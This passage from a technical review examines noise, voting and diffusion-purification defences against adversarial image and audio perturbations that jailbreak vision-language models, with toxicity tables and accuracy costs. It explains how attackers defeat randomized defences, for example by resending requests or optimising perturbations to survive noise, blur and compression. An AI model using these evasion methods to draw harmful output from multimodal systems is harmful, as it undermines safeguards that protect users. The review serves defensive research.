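In theory, voting helps only if the attack fails on most copies. If the attack had an independent 30% chance of working on each of ten copies, it would win at least six votes only 5% of the time. At 70%, it would do so 85% of the time, so voting would make the attack more reliable. The attacker can also resend the same image, because the defence draws new noise for every request. A 5% chance per request becomes a 99% chance of at least one success over 100 requests.

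The grouping is fairly crude. The program always splits the ten answers into two groups, even when they all agree, and it does so by similarity without checking whether they are harmful.

SmoothGuard had little effect on ordinary answers. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, Qwen's scores rose slightly and LLaVA's fell slightly. In a separate test on Qwen, accuracy was best at a sigma between 0.1 and 0.2 and declined above 0.3. The larger drawback is computation, since the model has to write ten answers to every request. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. Su and colleagues also describe adding noise to audio, but they tested only images.

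### Purifying the image and training on noise

Wang and colleagues combined two defences. The first, DiffPure, cleans the image with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise a little at a time. DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to the image over a set number of steps, which masks the fine pattern of the perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise over the same number of steps and reconstructs a likely picture from what remains.

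The first test used MiniGPT-4-13B without further training. With a clean picture, 34.8% of its outputs were toxic.

| Image | Not purified | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 44.1 | 44.3 | – | – |
| Optimised, limit 16 | 53.6 | 45.0 | 37.6 | 37.7 |
| Optimised, limit 32 | 59.4 | 45.5 | 43.8 | 42.3 |
| Optimised, limit 64 | 67.2 | 44.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 |

After 50 purification steps, all the optimised images produced almost the same rate as plain noise, however strong the original attack was. Purification seems to have removed the attacker's advantage, but the purified images still affect the model much as random noise does.

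Wang and colleagues subtracted the clean picture from the purified one to examine the remaining noise. Before purification, the noise values clearly didn't follow a normal distribution. After 50 to 150 steps they came much closer, though the definition of "Gaussian-like" generously allowed a kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are) of up to 6, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. A distribution of values also doesn't show whether errors in neighbouring pixels are independent, so the remaining noise could be close to Gaussian without being white. A comparison inside MiniGPT-4's image encoder gives more direct support, because the purified image was closer there to a picture with ordinary Gaussian noise than the optimised image was.

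The second defence trains the model to tolerate such noise. The training set, Robust-VLGuard, has 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 ordinary ones. Half of the safety examples have a matching image, and the rest have an unrelated image or none, because an attacker's image often has nothing to do with the request. Training added Gaussian noise to 70% of the images, with sigma chosen at random between 0.01 and 0.15. It updated only the image encoder and, in MiniGPT-4, the connector, and took about three hours on one GPU.

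The next table shows the toxicity rates of the fine-tuned models. The last three columns give the rate for an optimised image without purification, after 50 purification steps, and after 100.

| Fine-tuned model | Clean | Noise | Limit 16 | Limit 32 | Limit 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9 | 34.5 | 72.5 → 31.4 → 28.2 | 70.6 → 33.4 → 33.4 | 57.3 → 40.9 → 35.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.6 | 42.3 | 62.6 → 42.7 → 42.8 | 62.5 → 43.9 → 44.1 | 57.5 → 42.1 → 40.5 |
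| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0 | 16.5 | 47.4 → 16.0 → 15.8 | 53.7 → 13.6 → 15.2 | 60.2 → 30.3 → 10.6 |

For MiniGPT-4, 50 steps of purification lowered the rate of toxic text for the optimised image with a limit of 32 from 53.7% to 13.6%, which isn't clearly different from the clean rate of 16.0%. The defence needed both fine-tuning and purification, since fine-tuning alone left the model open to the optimised image and purification alone left the rate at about 45%. The strongest images needed more steps. At a limit of 64, MiniGPT-4 still produced toxic text 30.3% of the time after 50 steps, but 10.6% after 100.

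Wang and colleagues don't report results for training on the same examples without noise, so it is less clear how much of the benefit came from the noise. The closest comparison is with VLGuard, an older safety dataset. With clean images, InternVL2 trained on VLGuard was slightly less toxic (27.7%) than the version trained on Robust-VLGuard, but its toxicity rate rose by 12.2 points under noise, compared with 4.6 points for the Robust-VLGuard version. This suggests that training on noisy images helped, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

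Fine-tuning on Robust-VLGuard moderately reduced helpfulness in two of the three models. On MM-Vet with clean images, InternVL2's score fell from 59.9% to 56.2% and LLaVA's from 33.0% to 30.3%, while MiniGPT-4's rose slightly, from 26.7% to 26.9%. Training on VLGuard instead lowered InternVL2's score by 17 points. With noisy images, InternVL2 and LLaVA lost less than two points relative to the original models after training on Robust-VLGuard, and MiniGPT-4 gained 3.3.

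These scores don't include purification, which probably has a drawback of its own. The diffusion model works only at 256 by 256 pixels, so the software has to shrink larger pictures and then enlarge them, which could make small lettering unreadable. Resizing alone can also weaken a finely tuned perturbation, so a test with resizing but no diffusion model would show how much protection the diffusion model adds.

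### What the noise costs in accuracy

In *Leave My Images Alone*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed faint perturbations that people could add to their own photographs before posting them, so that a vision-language model would refuse to answer questions about the images. Their test of noise reversed the usual roles, because the "attacker" who perturbs the image is protecting their privacy and the person who adds noise is trying to get around that protection.

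Without noise, LLaVA-1.5 refused more than 90% of the questions. Gaussian noise with a sigma of 0.02 lowered the refusal rate to almost zero, even though the perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 0.03. Noise therefore doesn't have to be stronger than a finely tuned perturbation to disrupt it. One step of diffusion purification lowered the refusal rate to below 20%, and two steps lowered it to nearly zero.

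The same noise reduced accuracy on clean photographs from 92% to about 80%. One step of purification reduced it to 82% and made answers 8% slower, while two steps reduced it to 78% and made answers 13% slower. Shao and colleagues conclude that noise is an inadequate countermeasure because of this loss of accuracy.

The loss from noise is surprisingly large compared with other results. Lee and colleagues and Saxena and colleagues found no drop in accuracy at a sigma of 0.02 in newer models, and LLaVA-1.5 lost less than two points on MM-Vet at a sigma of 0.1. With only 100 questions, chance could explain part of the difference, and the software may have used a different scale for sigma. The loss of performance from this defence is therefore uncertain, and a developer would have to measure it on the model in question.

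### Perturbations built to survive noise

None of these noise or purification experiments shows what happens when the attacker prepares for the defence. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work, which is why they wanted a proof. An attacker who knows the defender will add noise can look for a perturbation that works on average over many noisy copies of an image instead of on one exact image.

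In *SteeringFrames*, Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) tested this on open models, using perturbations in a border around a picture or in a short sound before speech. They prepared one version of the perturbations without regard to defences and another to withstand compression, noise and blur. They then scored how useful the models' answers to harmful requests were, from 0 to 1.

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a very slight blur lowered the score for the unprepared version from 0.39 to 0.16 and left accuracy on ordinary picture questions at 70%. The prepared version still worked after mild blur and compression. Reducing its score to the no-attack level took enough blur to lower accuracy to 64%, or enough compression to lower it to 60%. Gaussian noise followed the same pattern. The fall to 64% is about 1.5 standard errors on 265 questions, so the loss of accuracy from blurring is less certain than the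 loss from compression.

In the audio tests on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, noise at an SNR of 10 dB stopped the unprepared sound and lowered accuracy on questions about recordings by at most 4.3%. The prepared sound kept working until the noise was as loud as the speech, at 0 dB, which lowered accuracy by 9.2%. Noise could cause many more errors in a voice assistant that has to understand every word. In the earlier tests of Whisper, more than a third of the characters were wrong at 0 dB. Defending by heavily compressing the audio lowered accuracy less, by 3.3%.

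Preparing the attack for the defences didn't weaken it. With no defence in place, the prepared version averaged 0.42 across three vision-language models and the unprepared version averaged 0.39. A developer who tests noise only against unprepared perturbations will therefore overestimate the protection noise gives.

The prepared images failed against changes that Bissenali and colleagues had not prepared them for. Cropping the images slightly at random brought the score close to its level without an attack, with no clear loss of accuracy. This defence may work only until attackers prepare for it too, and Bissenali and colleagues name that preparation as the next step.
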